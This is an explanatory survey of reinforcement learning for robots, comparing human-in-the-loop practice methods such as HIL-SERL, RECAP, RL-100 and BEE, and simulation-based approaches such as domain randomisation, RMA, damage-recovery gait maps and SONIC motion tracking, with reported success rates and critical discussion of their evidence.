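HIL-SERL extends SERL to harder tasks by adding human takeovers during practice. It stores the person's actions in both the demonstration data and the practice data, so they appear more often in training batches. HG-DAgger instead trains the policy to copy the corrections, but even expert operators can't always give the best action (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*). HIL-SERL uses the reward to judge each action by its results, so the policy can improve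 on the person's movements.

Luo and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. Each success rate comes from 100 trials:

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | HG-DAgger: success, time per attempt | HIL-SERL: success, time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a cable | 1.25 h | 95%, 7.2 s | 100%, 4.2 s |
| Insert a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79%, 6.7 s | 100%, 3.3 s |
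| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 h | 41%, 20.3 s | 100%, 8.8 s |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29%, 8.3 s | 100%, 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26%, 13.4 s | 100%, 6.7 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2%, 9.1 s | 100%, 7.2 s |

The discount factor explains much of the difference in speed. For the memory card, success after 4.8 seconds is worth about three times as much as success after 8.3 seconds, measured from the start of an attempt, so practice favours quicker movements. Cloning trains a policy to copy a person's movements, with no reward for being faster than that person.

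The robot also learned to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. After 75 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 100 of 100 trials. The movement is too fast for a person to correct usefully, so the team supplied 30 demonstrations and no corrections. A policy trained only to imitate 50 demonstrations succeeded in 8 of 100 trials.

Other tasks depended heavily on the corrections. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot succeeded in 48% of trials with the memory card and none with the dashboard panel. Without demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded at either. The team also tried learning an adjustment to an existing policy, which had worked best for Schoettler's team, but this failed every trial on both tasks. The cloned policy it started from rarely succeeded, whereas Schoettler's hand-written program already inserted the plug much of the time.

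A person can also correct too much. The HIL-SERL team warns that long takeovers that end in success make the value function too optimistic, especially early in training. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in a related method, where a person's rescue can raise the estimated value of the mistake that made it necessary. The ReF-HIL method therefore lowers the value of up to ten actions just before a takeover, about one second of movement. In tests on five tasks, with 20 demonstrations each, the robot first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished at 91.7% to 100%. Its overall results were better than those from the ReF-HIL team's own runs of HIL-SERL.

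### Replacing the person with one recording

AutoSERL replaces the person's corrections with rules based on one demonstration and on the two recovery points that someone has marked on it. One is a safe position to which the arm can retreat, and the other is a position where the object in the robot's hand is in stable contact with its target. Liu and colleagues then apply these rules during practice:

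1. A window of recorded positions moves along the demonstration, one position per time step.
2. The program finds the position in the window that is nearest to the arm. If it is more than 2 cm away, and reaching it doesn't mean going backwards along the recording, a motion planner brings the arm to within 5 mm of it.
3. If the arm makes less than 5 mm of progress along the recording in 20 steps, and is between the two recovery points, the program treats it as stuck. The planner moves it to the safe position and replays the recording up to the contact point.
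4. When an attempt succeeds with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches these rules off and the robot practises alone.

The team tested six tasks without varying the scene. SERL and HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations each. The cloned policies had 20 demonstrations for the insertions, 10 for hanging objects on a hook and 1 for the drawer.

| Task | AutoSERL: minutes to 50/50 | HIL-SERL: minutes to 50/50 | SERL after AutoSERL's time | Cloned policy |
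|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 | 6 | 20/50 | 5/50 |
| Insert a plug | 8 | 8 | 0/50 | 2/50 |
| Hang a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0/50 | 37/50 |
| Hang a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6/50 | 38/50 |
| Hang a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0/50 | 0/50 |
| Open a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0/50 | 35/50 |

HIL-SERL also succeeded in all 50 trials of every task, which supports its original results, though in an easier setting. A policy cloned from one demonstration opened the drawer in 70% of trials, so the fixed scene evidently made that task fairly easy. The training times are harder to interpret because they depend on how skilfully the operator corrected the robot, and because the team repeated training with five random seeds only for the plug task.

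The two kinds of intervention depend on each other. Without the recovery rule, AutoSERL did worse than SERL, because the moving window could guide the arm into positions where it was likely to get stuck. On the drawer task, leaving the rules on throughout training made the policy worse after about 19,500 steps. Once the robot practised alone, it could improve on the recorded demonstration, as with one plug demonstration that took 99 steps when the trained policy needed only 54.

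AutoSERL's rules suit tasks where the robot brings a held object to a single target and failures are similar. If the robot dropped the plug, for example, returning the arm to a recorded position would not pick it up. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one recording gives too little information to recover from very varied failures.

### Where the practised policies fail

The perfect scores apply to a small range of starting positions and angles. In HIL-SERL, the starting position for the memory card task varied by 4 cm in each horizontal direction and the angle by 6 degrees. For the solid-state drive, they varied by 2 cm and 1 degree. The policy receives the gripper's position relative to where the attempt began, so moving the motherboard a little looks much like starting from a different place. In demonstrations, the robot inserted the card while someone moved the motherboard, and picked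 up objects again after someone forced the gripper open. But HIL-SERL gives no success rates for these disturbances and did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings. It suggests practising longer over a wider range. Extending a 4 cm square to 40 cm would make the area 100 times as large, though the practice time might grow by much less.

Changes in lighting or background can make a robot fail even when nothing has moved. *Semantics-to-Contact* (Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies trained on real robots often overfit to the look of the training scene. In its tests on six contact tasks, the comparison methods almost always failed under visual disturbances. The paper's system uses a vision-language model to find the target and a motion planner to bring the gripper close. A policy learned through practice then makes small corrections using force readings and wrist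 cameras. During practice, a program replaces the background in the camera images with random textures and varies the objects' colours and brightness. The paper reports that this system kept a high success rate, but it works only if the program correctly separates the objects from the background.

Handling a different part is harder, because it can change the forces as well as the image. SERL, HIL-SERL and AutoSERL were trained and tested on the same parts, so their scores don't show how well they would handle a longer plug or a stiffer cable. HIL-SERL also trains each task from scratch. Starting from a large pretrained policy might help, but practising with a policy that has billions of parameters raises other problems.

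New lighting can also cause errors in the success detector, which was trained on a few minutes of data from the original scene. These errors matter only if practice resumes, because a finished policy runs without the detector. During practice, the robot gets no reward for successes the detector misses, and rewards for false successes can make a good policy worse.

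## Can practice improve a policy first trained on demonstrations?

In SERL and HIL-SERL, robots practised with small networks, each trained for one task, whereas a VLA can already attempt many tasks after training on demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's post *π\*0.6* (2025) says that getting such a robot to succeed half of the time isn't hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

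### What copying leaves out

A cloned policy copies its demonstrators' pace, which is often slower than necessary. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL-100* that delays in remote control lead people to move slowly and cautiously.

Playing the learned movements back faster soon stops working. Humanoid, which builds humanoid robots for factories and warehouses, explains in its post *KinetIQ Ascend* that a gripper can close only so fast. Beyond a certain speed, the arm starts to pull back before the gripper has hold of the object.

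Demonstrations also contain little information about failure. A policy can outperform its average demonstrator if developers select the best recordings or label them by quality, as they did for π0.7. But to become faster or more reliable than the best recordings, it generally needs data on the results of its own actions.

### Why large policies are hard to train this way

A common way to reinforce a good action is to raise its probability, which requires computing log π(a | o). If the policy's actions follow a bell curve, this is a short formula. A flow-matching policy instead turns random noise z into an action over several steps, and the probability of the result depends on how those steps stretched or squeezed the space around it:

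log π(a | o) = log p(z) − ∫ div b(Aₜ, t, o) dt

Here b is the direction that the network outputs at time t, and div b measures how fast neighbouring points move apart. For a chunk of 50 actions with 14 numbers each, b has 700 components, and the computer would have to repeat the calculation for every chunk in every training round.

Memory is another constraint. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a vision-language-action model that needs up to 62.5 GB of memory on each processor to train on just eight examples at a time.

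Robot time is even scarcer. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, makes a few updates and then needs new attempts from the updated policy. A simulator can supply thousands, but a robot that takes 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt makes only 18 attempts an hour.

### RECAP, step by step

RECAP avoids the probability calculation by turning the problem back into supervised learning. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used it to train a VLA of that name at Physical Intelligence, and presented the 2026 version of the paper at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. After pretraining and some demonstrations of the task, the method works as follows:

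1. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A program converts the label into rewards. Each step earns −1, except that the last step earns 0 after a success and a large negative number after a failure.
4. The team trains a value function V on all the data for the task. In a successful attempt, V should equal minus the number of steps remaining.
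5. The program computes the advantage of each recorded action. It labels the action "positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive label.
6. The team retrains the policy on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra line of text in the input.
7. The robot runs the new policy with the label set to "positive", and the cycle can start again.

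The advantage compares what happened over the next N steps with what the value function expected:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts 40 more steps, so V is −40. Ten steps later the robot has collected a reward of −10. If 30 steps now remain, as predicted, the advantage is zero. If 25 remain, the advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = +5, because the robot made 15 steps' worth of progress in 10. If the robot dropped something and 50 remain, the advantage is −10 − 50 + 40 = −20.

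An advantage of +5 gets a positive label only if it exceeds the threshold. Amin's team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data qualified. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they raised the threshold so that only about 10% did.

Suppose a robot grasped a cup by the rim in 70% of its attempts and by the handle in 30%, and the program labelled 20% of the rim grasps and 80% of the handle grasps positive. Positive rim grasps then make up 14% of all attempts and positive handle grasps 24%, so 63% of the positive examples are handle grasps. A policy that has learned this distribution will choose the handle 63% of the time, instead of 30%, when its input contains the positive label. However, it can't learn a grasp that neither the robot nor the operators ever tried. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on random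 variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions.

The value function also has to link a failure to the action that caused it. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter, the handled basket of an espresso machine, because it picked the basket up at a bad angle. During task training, the team used N = 50, which is one second at the robot's 50 commands a second. The grasp therefore gets a low advantage only if the value estimate reflects the bad angle within about a second. If the estimate reflects the problem only when the portafilter jams, the insertion movements get the negative labels instead.

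### Laundry, espresso and boxes

The team tested RECAP on a stationary robot with two arms and three cameras. Their main tests had these criteria for success:

| Task | What counted as success | Practice data |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | one item folded and stacked within 200 seconds | two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections |
| Varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | shirt folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 attempts without corrections, 287 with |
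| Double espresso | all steps within 200 seconds, with no critical mistake such as a spill | 414 attempts without corrections, 429 with |
| Cardboard boxes | flat sheet turned into a stacked box within 600 seconds | two rounds, each with 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with |

The baselines included pretrained models with no further training on the task. The most informative was π\*0.6 after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task but before any practice, because comparing it with the final model shows what the practice data added.

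On varied laundry and espresso, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Throughput rose by 50% on T-shirts and shorts. On boxes, it fell after the first round, then reached about twice its original level after the second. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, though some box stages were at about 90%. The company measured these results itself, using its raters' judgements, and the paper presents most of them as bars with standard errors instead of counts of successes.

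Much of the gain must have come from speed. If the success rate rises from 80% to 90%, the failure rate halves, but throughput increases by only 12.5% at the same pace. To double throughput, the robot would also have to make 78% more attempts per hour.

The team compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same practice data on T-shirts and shorts. One was a version of PPO, and the other copied actions more strongly when they had higher advantages. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP. The large batches of stored data may explain the PPO result, since the team had to restrict each update severely to keep training stable. Humanoid later reported large gains using PPO with a continuous supply of new attempts.

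In another experiment, the team tried to stop the policy from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often made this mistake, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time, although the paper does not state the number of test trials. It is also unclear whether practice alone fixed the fault, because the main text says the team used no corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 attempts without corrections and 658 with them.

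The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours, according to the paper. The company's post describes a run from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, or 18 hours. Either run shows that the hardware and software could operate for many hours, but not that every drink was good. At a 90% success rate, about 20 of every 200 drinks would fail.

### The work that people still did

People demonstrated the tasks, reset the scenes and judged every attempt. Experts also corrected the robot in 51% of the espresso attempts, 39% of the varied laundry attempts and 38% of the box attempts. The T-shirt task needed no corrections during practice, and the team found it hard to correct the robot once it was nearly as fast as the expert.

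Labeling every correction as positive assumes that the expert always acts well, which Amin's team acknowledge isn't guaranteed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and rely on practice to improve speed and finer details.

### RL-100

In RL-100, Lei and colleagues started with a small diffusion policy for each task. The policy turns noise into an action over several steps and adds a little fresh noise at each one, so each step has a bell-curve probability, even though the whole sequence doesn't. RL-100 applies PPO to these steps and gives all the steps behind one action the same advantage. Most of the training uses stored attempts, and RL-100 accepts an update only if the performance estimated from that data improves. A shorter period of training on new attempts follows.

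The tests covered eight tasks, including folding towels, pouring and unscrewing. In the team's own trials, the better of two imitation policies succeeded in 271 of 400 attempts. Training on stored attempts raised this to 367 of 400. After the final stage, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 trials, 450 with the ordinary policy and 550 with a faster version that generates each action in one step. For safety reasons, the team didn't test the faster version on removing oranges from a juicer.

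The faster policy folded towels successfully 250 times in a row, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval starting at 98.5%. Most other results were 50 successes in 50 attempts, for which the interval starts at about 93%. The demonstrations took 12.5 hours in total, but the robots then practised for about 85 hours over about 7,000 attempts. For all but one task, a person watched and pressed a key to mark each success.

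The robots also became faster. In the time an expert operator needed to push a T-shaped block into place 17 times, the trained robot did it 20 times. The robots did not keep their perfect score when conditions changed. With other objects in the way, success at pushing the block fell to 80%, and pouring into a new container succeeded only 60% of the time after further training.

### A small policy on top of a frozen one

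The large model doesn't have to change during practice at all. In PLD, short for Probe, Learn, Distill, Xiao and colleagues freeze the VLA and train a small second policy that adds a correction to each of its actions:

action = VLA's action + correction, with the correction kept within a set limit

The small policy outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, so ordinary RL with a value function works. Training starts with recordings of successful attempts by the vision-language-action model (VLA), so the VLA must succeed at least occasionally.

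The team then uses the small policy to improve the VLA. The VLA runs for a random number of steps, the small policy takes over and finishes the task, and the team fine-tunes the VLA on the successful recordings. Because the VLA runs first, the recordings cover positions that it reaches itself and show how to recover from its mistakes, as with DAgger.

The team collected 200 human demonstrations on a real arm, and the small policies reached 100% success on two tasks within two hours of training. After fine-tuning on 200 PLD recordings, the VLA picked up a cube in 30 of 30 trials. It succeeded in 16 of 30 with recordings from a specialist trained without the VLA's guidance, and in 10 of 30 with human data. The other two versions often pushed the cube into a corner and got stuck, a situation that only the PLD data covered. All three versions succeeded at peg insertion in 30 of 30 trials. But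 human demonstrations were better in a simulated test of long tasks.

DSRL leaves even the final action to the large model and changes only the noise that the model starts from. In the earlier example of steering around an obstacle, a starting noise of 0.5 led to one side and −0.5 to the other. If something blocked one side, RL could learn to choose noise that leads to the other. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) reports that DSRL needed at least five to ten times fewer samples than existing methods in simulation. But the robot can only choose among actions that the frozen model can already produce, so DSRL should help little if none of them works.

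### Learning how much to trust a correction

BEE also adds a small policy to a frozen VLA, but uses human corrections to limit what that policy can do. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, found that people corrected some joints consistently and others quite variably, with a roughly threefold difference in spread. A separate network therefore predicts both the likely correction and its spread σ for each number i in the action. Training keeps the average of

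(aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

close to or below a fixed limit, where a is the new action and â is the predicted human one. A deviation of 0.1 contributes 1 to the average if σ is 0.1, but only 0.11 if σ is 0.3. The policy stays close to the person where people agree and has more freedom elsewhere.

The team compared BEE with DSRL and with RLT, which adjusts a frozen VLA's actions but doesn't model the spread of the corrections. Each success rate comes from 60 trials:

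| Task | VLA before practice | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger, final phase only | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Align a cloth, final phase only | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Place a bowl, in simulation | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

BEE did best on average, but its lead varied a lot between tasks. DSRL was nearly as good on the charger task. RLT reached 96.7% on that task with about three times as much practice data, so part of BEE's advantage is faster learning. Most of the team work for the robot maker AgiBot, and they had to write their own version of RLT because no public code existed, so an independent comparison could give different results.

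BEE used only 90 attempts per real task, including about 20 recorded in advance, but the VLA had already learned each task from 200 to 900 demonstrations. People controlled the robot for 12% to 17% of the practice steps on the charger and snack tasks, and 65% on the cloth-alignment task.

### Does the curve lead to 100%?

The company Humanoid is aiming for 99.9% success at human speed or faster, and claims to have "line of sight" to that target. Its KinetIQ Ascend system uses PPO to train a vision-language-action model on real robots. The model turns initial noise into an action over several steps, and the system adds random noise at one of them to make the probability calculation manageable.

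The company reports these results for its own two-armed robot:

| Task | Practice time | Success rate | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move bearing rings to a conveyor | about 5 days | 60% to 67% of individual grasps | 291 to 412 rings an hour |
| Hand over a bottle | about 3 days | 80% to 98% | up 85% |
| Lift a tote (a storage box) | about 4 days | 77.6% to 98.9% | 122 to 279 totes an hour |

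During training, the robot ran the old policy in about 10% of attempts as a comparison. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the old policy's reward rose just as much, so the improvement came from a change in the surroundings. This check makes the reported gains more credible, and few robotics teams describe one. But the post omits the number of evaluation trials and includes no measurements by anyone outside the company.

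Practice also caused the arm that wasn't doing the task to drift slowly over a long run. The reward depended only on the movements that the robot carried out and did nothing to keep successive chunks consistent with one another. Humanoid added a term to the loss to prevent the drift.

The claim about 100% rests on a different comparison. The success curve on the real robot has so far followed the curve from a simulated version of the task, which goes on to reach 100%. Humanoid concludes that the real robot needs only more time and computing. However, two quite different futures can look almost the same at this stage. Suppose failures start at 20% and fall to 2% after three days. In one case they keep falling towards zero, and in the other 1% of attempts fail for a reason that practice doesn't fix:

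| Day | Failures falling towards 0% | Failures falling towards 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

A few hundred trials a day would not reliably distinguish the two cases in the first three days. By day nine, the second robot fails about 50 times as often as the first. The simulation can't show which case applies, because rare failures may come from conditions it leaves out, such as a cracked tote or a worn gripper.

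Establishing the success rate requires enough trials at the final level of performance. The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval reaches 99.9% after about 3,700 successes without a failure, or about 5,600 trials with one failure. At 279 totes an hour, the shorter test would take a little over 13 hours. Humanoid could therefore test its target directly on this task, provided the trials included the variety of totes and positions the robot would encounter at work.

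## How does training in simulation prepare a robot for changed conditions?

Practice on a real robot covers only the conditions that occur during that practice. A robot that spends four days lifting totes learns little about an oily floor or a weakened motor. In a simulator, a developer can change the floor and the motors every few seconds, and falls don't damage any hardware.

### Why legged robots mostly learn in simulation

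Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) warn in *RMA* that collecting even three to five minutes of walking data on new ground may be infeasible, because an unprepared robot would fall often and damage itself. They trained the policy for the Unitree A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, entirely in simulation. A desktop computer with one graphics processor simulated 1.2 billion time steps in about 24 hours. At the robot's 100 time steps a second, that is 139 days of walking. Each attempt lasted at most ten seconds and ended early if the body sank or tipped too far, so training included at least 1.2 million attempts. The DayDreamer robot learned to walk on hardware in about an hour, but an hour of practice can include only a few kinds of ground.

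Walking also suits simulation because the policy can work with simple sensors. The A1's policy receives 30 numbers: the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, the tilt of its body and whether each foot touches the ground. A simulator can calculate these without rendering realistic images.

The training used no demonstrations. The reward increased with forward speed up to 0.35 metres a second and subtracted penalties for wasted effort, hard footfalls, slipping and jerky movement. When the full penalties applied from the start, the robot learned to stand still, so the team began with small penalties and gradually raised them.

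A simulated robot never quite matches the real one. Its motors respond differently, real ground varies more than simulated ground, and the equations for contact and soft surfaces are approximations. These differences make up the sim-to-real gap, and a robot whose policy relies on the simulator's exact behaviour may fall on its first real step.

### Training over a range of conditions

*Domain randomisation* deals with the gap by training one policy in many slightly different simulated worlds. Its objective adds an outer average to the usual objective of RL:

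maximise Eₑ[ E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ | e ] ], with e drawn from p(e)

Here e is a list of physical conditions, such as the friction of the ground, the robot's mass, the delay before a motor responds and the shape of the terrain. The developer chooses the distribution p(e). The computer repeatedly draws e from p(e), runs the policy under those conditions, and updates the policy to increase its average reward over many draws.

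Kumar's team used these ranges, among others:

| Condition | Training | Simulated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 |
| Payload | 0 to 6 kg | 0 to 7 kg |
| Motor strength, relative to normal | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 |
| Chance of new conditions at each step | 0.4% | 1% |

The last row means that conditions changed about every 2.5 seconds during training, often in the middle of a walk.

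A range that is too narrow may leave out the real world, while one that is too wide can make the policy timid. Suppose a floor lets a robot walk at any speed up to a limit c, and the robot falls if it goes faster. The reward is the robot's speed v, or −1 if it falls, and the robot can't measure c. If c is equally likely to lie anywhere between a and b, the expected reward for a speed v in that range is

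[v(b − v) − (v − a)] / (b − a)

The best speed depends on the range:

| Range of c in training | Best speed | On a floor with c = 1 | On a floor with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 | walks at 0.8 | falls |
| 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.4 | walks at 0.4 | walks at 0.4 |

With the wider range, the robot copes with the slippery floor but walks at half the speed on the ordinary one. It still falls on one in eight of the floors in its training range. A robot that knew c could walk at speed c on every floor, and its average speed would be 1 in both cases.

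The same loss appears in simulated tests by Kumar and colleagues. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation succeeded in 62.4% of attempts, and the team describe it as very conservative. A policy that received the true conditions succeeded in 76.2%.

### Inferring the conditions from movement

A real robot has no instrument that reports the friction under its feet. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), the method that Kumar's team developed, estimates the effect of such conditions from the robot's recent movement:

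1. In simulation, a small network compresses the true conditions, 17 numbers in all, into eight numbers z.
2. The policy receives z, the sensor readings and its own previous action. RL trains the policy and the compressing network together.
3. A second network, the adaptation module, receives the last half second of sensor readings and actions and produces an estimate ẑ. Supervised learning reduces the error ‖ẑ − z‖².
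4. On the real robot, the policy uses ẑ in place of z.

In step 3, the simulated robot walks using the estimate ẑ, which is poor at first. The module therefore learns from stumbling as well as smooth walking, much as DAgger collects data from the learner's own mistakes. The simulator supplies the correct z at every moment, so nobody has to label the data.

The method works because a joint's response to a command depends on the conditions. If the knee lags behind the angle the policy commands, the leg may be carrying extra weight or its motor may be weak. The module doesn't have to tell these causes apart if both require the same response. In simulation, RMA had a success rate of 73.5%, close to the 76.2% for the policy given the true conditions. When the team instead trained a network to predict the physical conditions themselves, the success rate was 56.5%. These are averages over three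 training runs with 1,000 attempts each.

RMA adapts in a fraction of a second because the parameters of both networks stay fixed on the robot and only ẑ changes. The module computes a new ẑ ten times a second. The policy uses the latest one to choose 100 actions a second. An earlier method that searched for a good z by trying values on the robot needed four to eight minutes of data.

To test this, the team wrapped the A1's feet in plastic and sent it across an oily plastic sheet. In one recorded run, the robot began to slip after about two seconds. Two of the numbers in ẑ then shifted, the knee torque rose, and the robot regained roughly its earlier rhythm. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs.

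Indoors, the A1 crossed a foam mattress in all five trials and managed a 15 cm step down in four of five. Even five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate of 48%. Outdoors, it never failed on sand or mud, and it succeeded 70% of the time on hiking-trail stairs, although its training had included no stairs. With the adaptation module switched off and more than 8 kg on its back, the robot rarely fell but didn't move forward.

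### Recovering from damage

RMA suits changes that alter how a leg responds, but a robot that loses a leg may need a completely different gait. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used a simulation of an undamaged six-legged robot to build a large stock of gaits that the real robot could choose from after it was damaged.

They described each gait by six numbers, the share of time that each leg spends on the ground. With five possible values per leg, this gives 15,625 kinds of gait. A program called MAP-Elites then looked for the fastest gait of each kind:

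1. It generates random gaits, simulates them and stores the fastest of each kind.
2. It picks a stored gait at random and slightly changes some of its 36 parameters.
3. It simulates the result and works out which kind of gait it is.
4. If the new gait is faster than the stored one of that kind, or none exists yet, it goes into the map.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4.

After 40 million simulated evaluations, which took about two weeks on one multi-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits with their simulated speeds.

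Damage makes many of these speeds wrong. To correct them, the robot tries a gait, measures its speed and updates its predictions with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar gaits have similar errors. The new prediction for a gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − P(χ))

where P gives the speeds from simulation, χ lists the gaits tried so far and m their measured speeds. The vector k holds the similarity of x to each tried gait, and the matrix K holds their similarities to one another plus an allowance for measurement noise. After a single trial, and ignoring the noise, this reduces to

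μ(x) = P(x) + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed)

Suppose the fastest gait in the map has a predicted speed of 0.30 metres a second, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.05, an error of −0.25. The predicted speed of a similar gait, with a similarity of 0.8 and a simulated speed of 0.29, then drops to 0.09. The predicted speed of a very different gait, with a similarity of 0.1 and a simulated speed of 0.26, drops only to about 0.24. The robot therefore tries something different next instead of testing dozens of variations on a gait that needs the broken leg. When choosing, it also gives some weight to gaits whose speed is uncertain. The search stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the highest prediction in the map.

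The team ran this search 40 times for each kind of damage, five times with each of eight separately built maps. The speeds below are medians in metres a second:

| Damage | Standard gait | Gait after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The standard gait reached 0.24 on an intact robot, and the robot with a shortened leg matched that speed after recovery. Across the four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. The middle 90% of searches took 3 to 16 trials and 24 to 134 seconds.

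Much of this speed comes from the map. When the team searched the 36 gait parameters directly with a similar statistical method, they found no gait that worked. The robot also only has to measure its walking speed with a depth camera, rather than identify the damage.

A minute of failed gaits is acceptable for a six-legged robot on flat ground but would be harder on a humanoid, which might fall in every trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a later variant, Reset-free Trial and Error, which uses the same kind of map but doesn't require anyone to return the robot to its starting point between trials.

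### Humanoids that follow human motion

A reward for walking forward does not teach a robot to dance or get up from the floor, so for years developers designed a new reward for each skill. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) replaced these rewards with the single task of following a recorded human movement as closely as possible. The recording shows where the body should be in every frame, so the policy gets a useful training signal throughout.

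The Nvidia team trained a network of 42 million parameters on 700 hours of motion capture, or more than 100 million frames, using 128 graphics processors for a week. They used very little robot data but a great deal of human data, and far more computing power than RMA, which was trained on a single desktop machine.

On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the policy followed 123 of 124 varied movements, compared with all 124 in simulation. The exact 95% confidence interval for the real result has a lower bound of about 95.6%. The definition of success is fairly generous, because an attempt fails only if the height of the body, a hand or a foot differs from the recording by more than 25 cm. The policy doesn't track the person's path across the room, so a robot that drifts sideways can still succeed.

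The position errors show where the sim-to-real gap remains:

| Part of the body | Average error in simulation | Average error on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 21.8 mm | 22.2 mm |
| Feet | 29.0 mm | 53.7 mm |
| All measured parts | 22.3 mm | 25.7 mm |

The upper body moves through air, which is easy to simulate, and its error barely changes. The error at the feet, which touch the ground, nearly doubles. This may not matter for a dance, but a 5 cm error could put a foot over the edge of a step.

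More data, larger networks and more computing all improved SONIC's results on movements outside its training set. On about 7,000 simulated clips of unfamiliar kinds of movement, the success rate was 98.0% with 1.2 million parameters and 99.6% with 42 million, a reduction in failures of four-fifths. Luo and colleagues also compared SONIC with earlier motion trackers in a different simulator. SONIC succeeded on 98.5% of the same clips and the best competitor on 82.0%. The competitors had learned from other, smaller collections of motion, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the method and how much to the data.

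A general policy can outperform a specialist. In simulated walking and running at commanded speeds of up to five metres a second, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs, while OpenHomie, a controller designed for locomotion, stayed upright in 86.

SONIC can also carry out commands from a VLA. In four of the team's five demonstration tasks, the VLA, GR00T N1.5, outputs 78 numbers at a time, 64 that encode a whole-body movement and 14 for the finger joints. SONIC turns the movement code into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced, so the VLA doesn't have to learn balance from its demonstrations.

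### Arms need some real data

VLA developers also use simulation on a large scale. Kadam and Parsa list 780,000 simulated trajectories in GR00T N1's training data and 7.2 million in Qwen-VLA's. But an arm usually relies on camera images, and simulated images look different from real ones. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (2026), Shi, Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 in simulation alone to put objects into a bowl, and it succeeded in only 6.3% of real attempts. Heavily randomising the simulated table and background raised this to 10.9%.

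Their method, RL-Co, combines simulated practice with a small set of real demonstrations:

1. People record 20 to 50 real demonstrations of the task.
2. A program replays these in the simulator and generates 1,000 successful variations.
3. The VLA learns from both sets, with the loss αL(simulated) + (1 − α)L(real).
4. The VLA then practises in the simulator with RL. Each update also includes the imitation loss on the real demonstrations, multiplied by a weight β.

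The real demonstrations in step 4 keep the policy from forgetting what real images and movements look like. Step 3 is necessary too. A policy trained without the simulated demonstrations still failed almost every simulated attempt after more than three million steps of practice.

Shi, Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond Imitation*, a workshop version of the same work, compared three ways of training π0.5 for the bowl task:

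| Training | Familiar conditions | Unseen objects | Unseen starting poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 71.9% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% | 31.3% | 55.0% |
| RL-Co | 81.3% | 56.3% | 70.0% |

The real demonstrations used toy fruit and vegetables, while the unseen objects included bowls and gloves. To test unseen starting poses, the team shifted the gripper by 5 cm and turned it by 30 degrees before the attempt. All three policies did worse under both changes, but simulated practice made the drop in performance smaller. Adding simulated demonstrations without practice helped mainly with the unseen starting poses.

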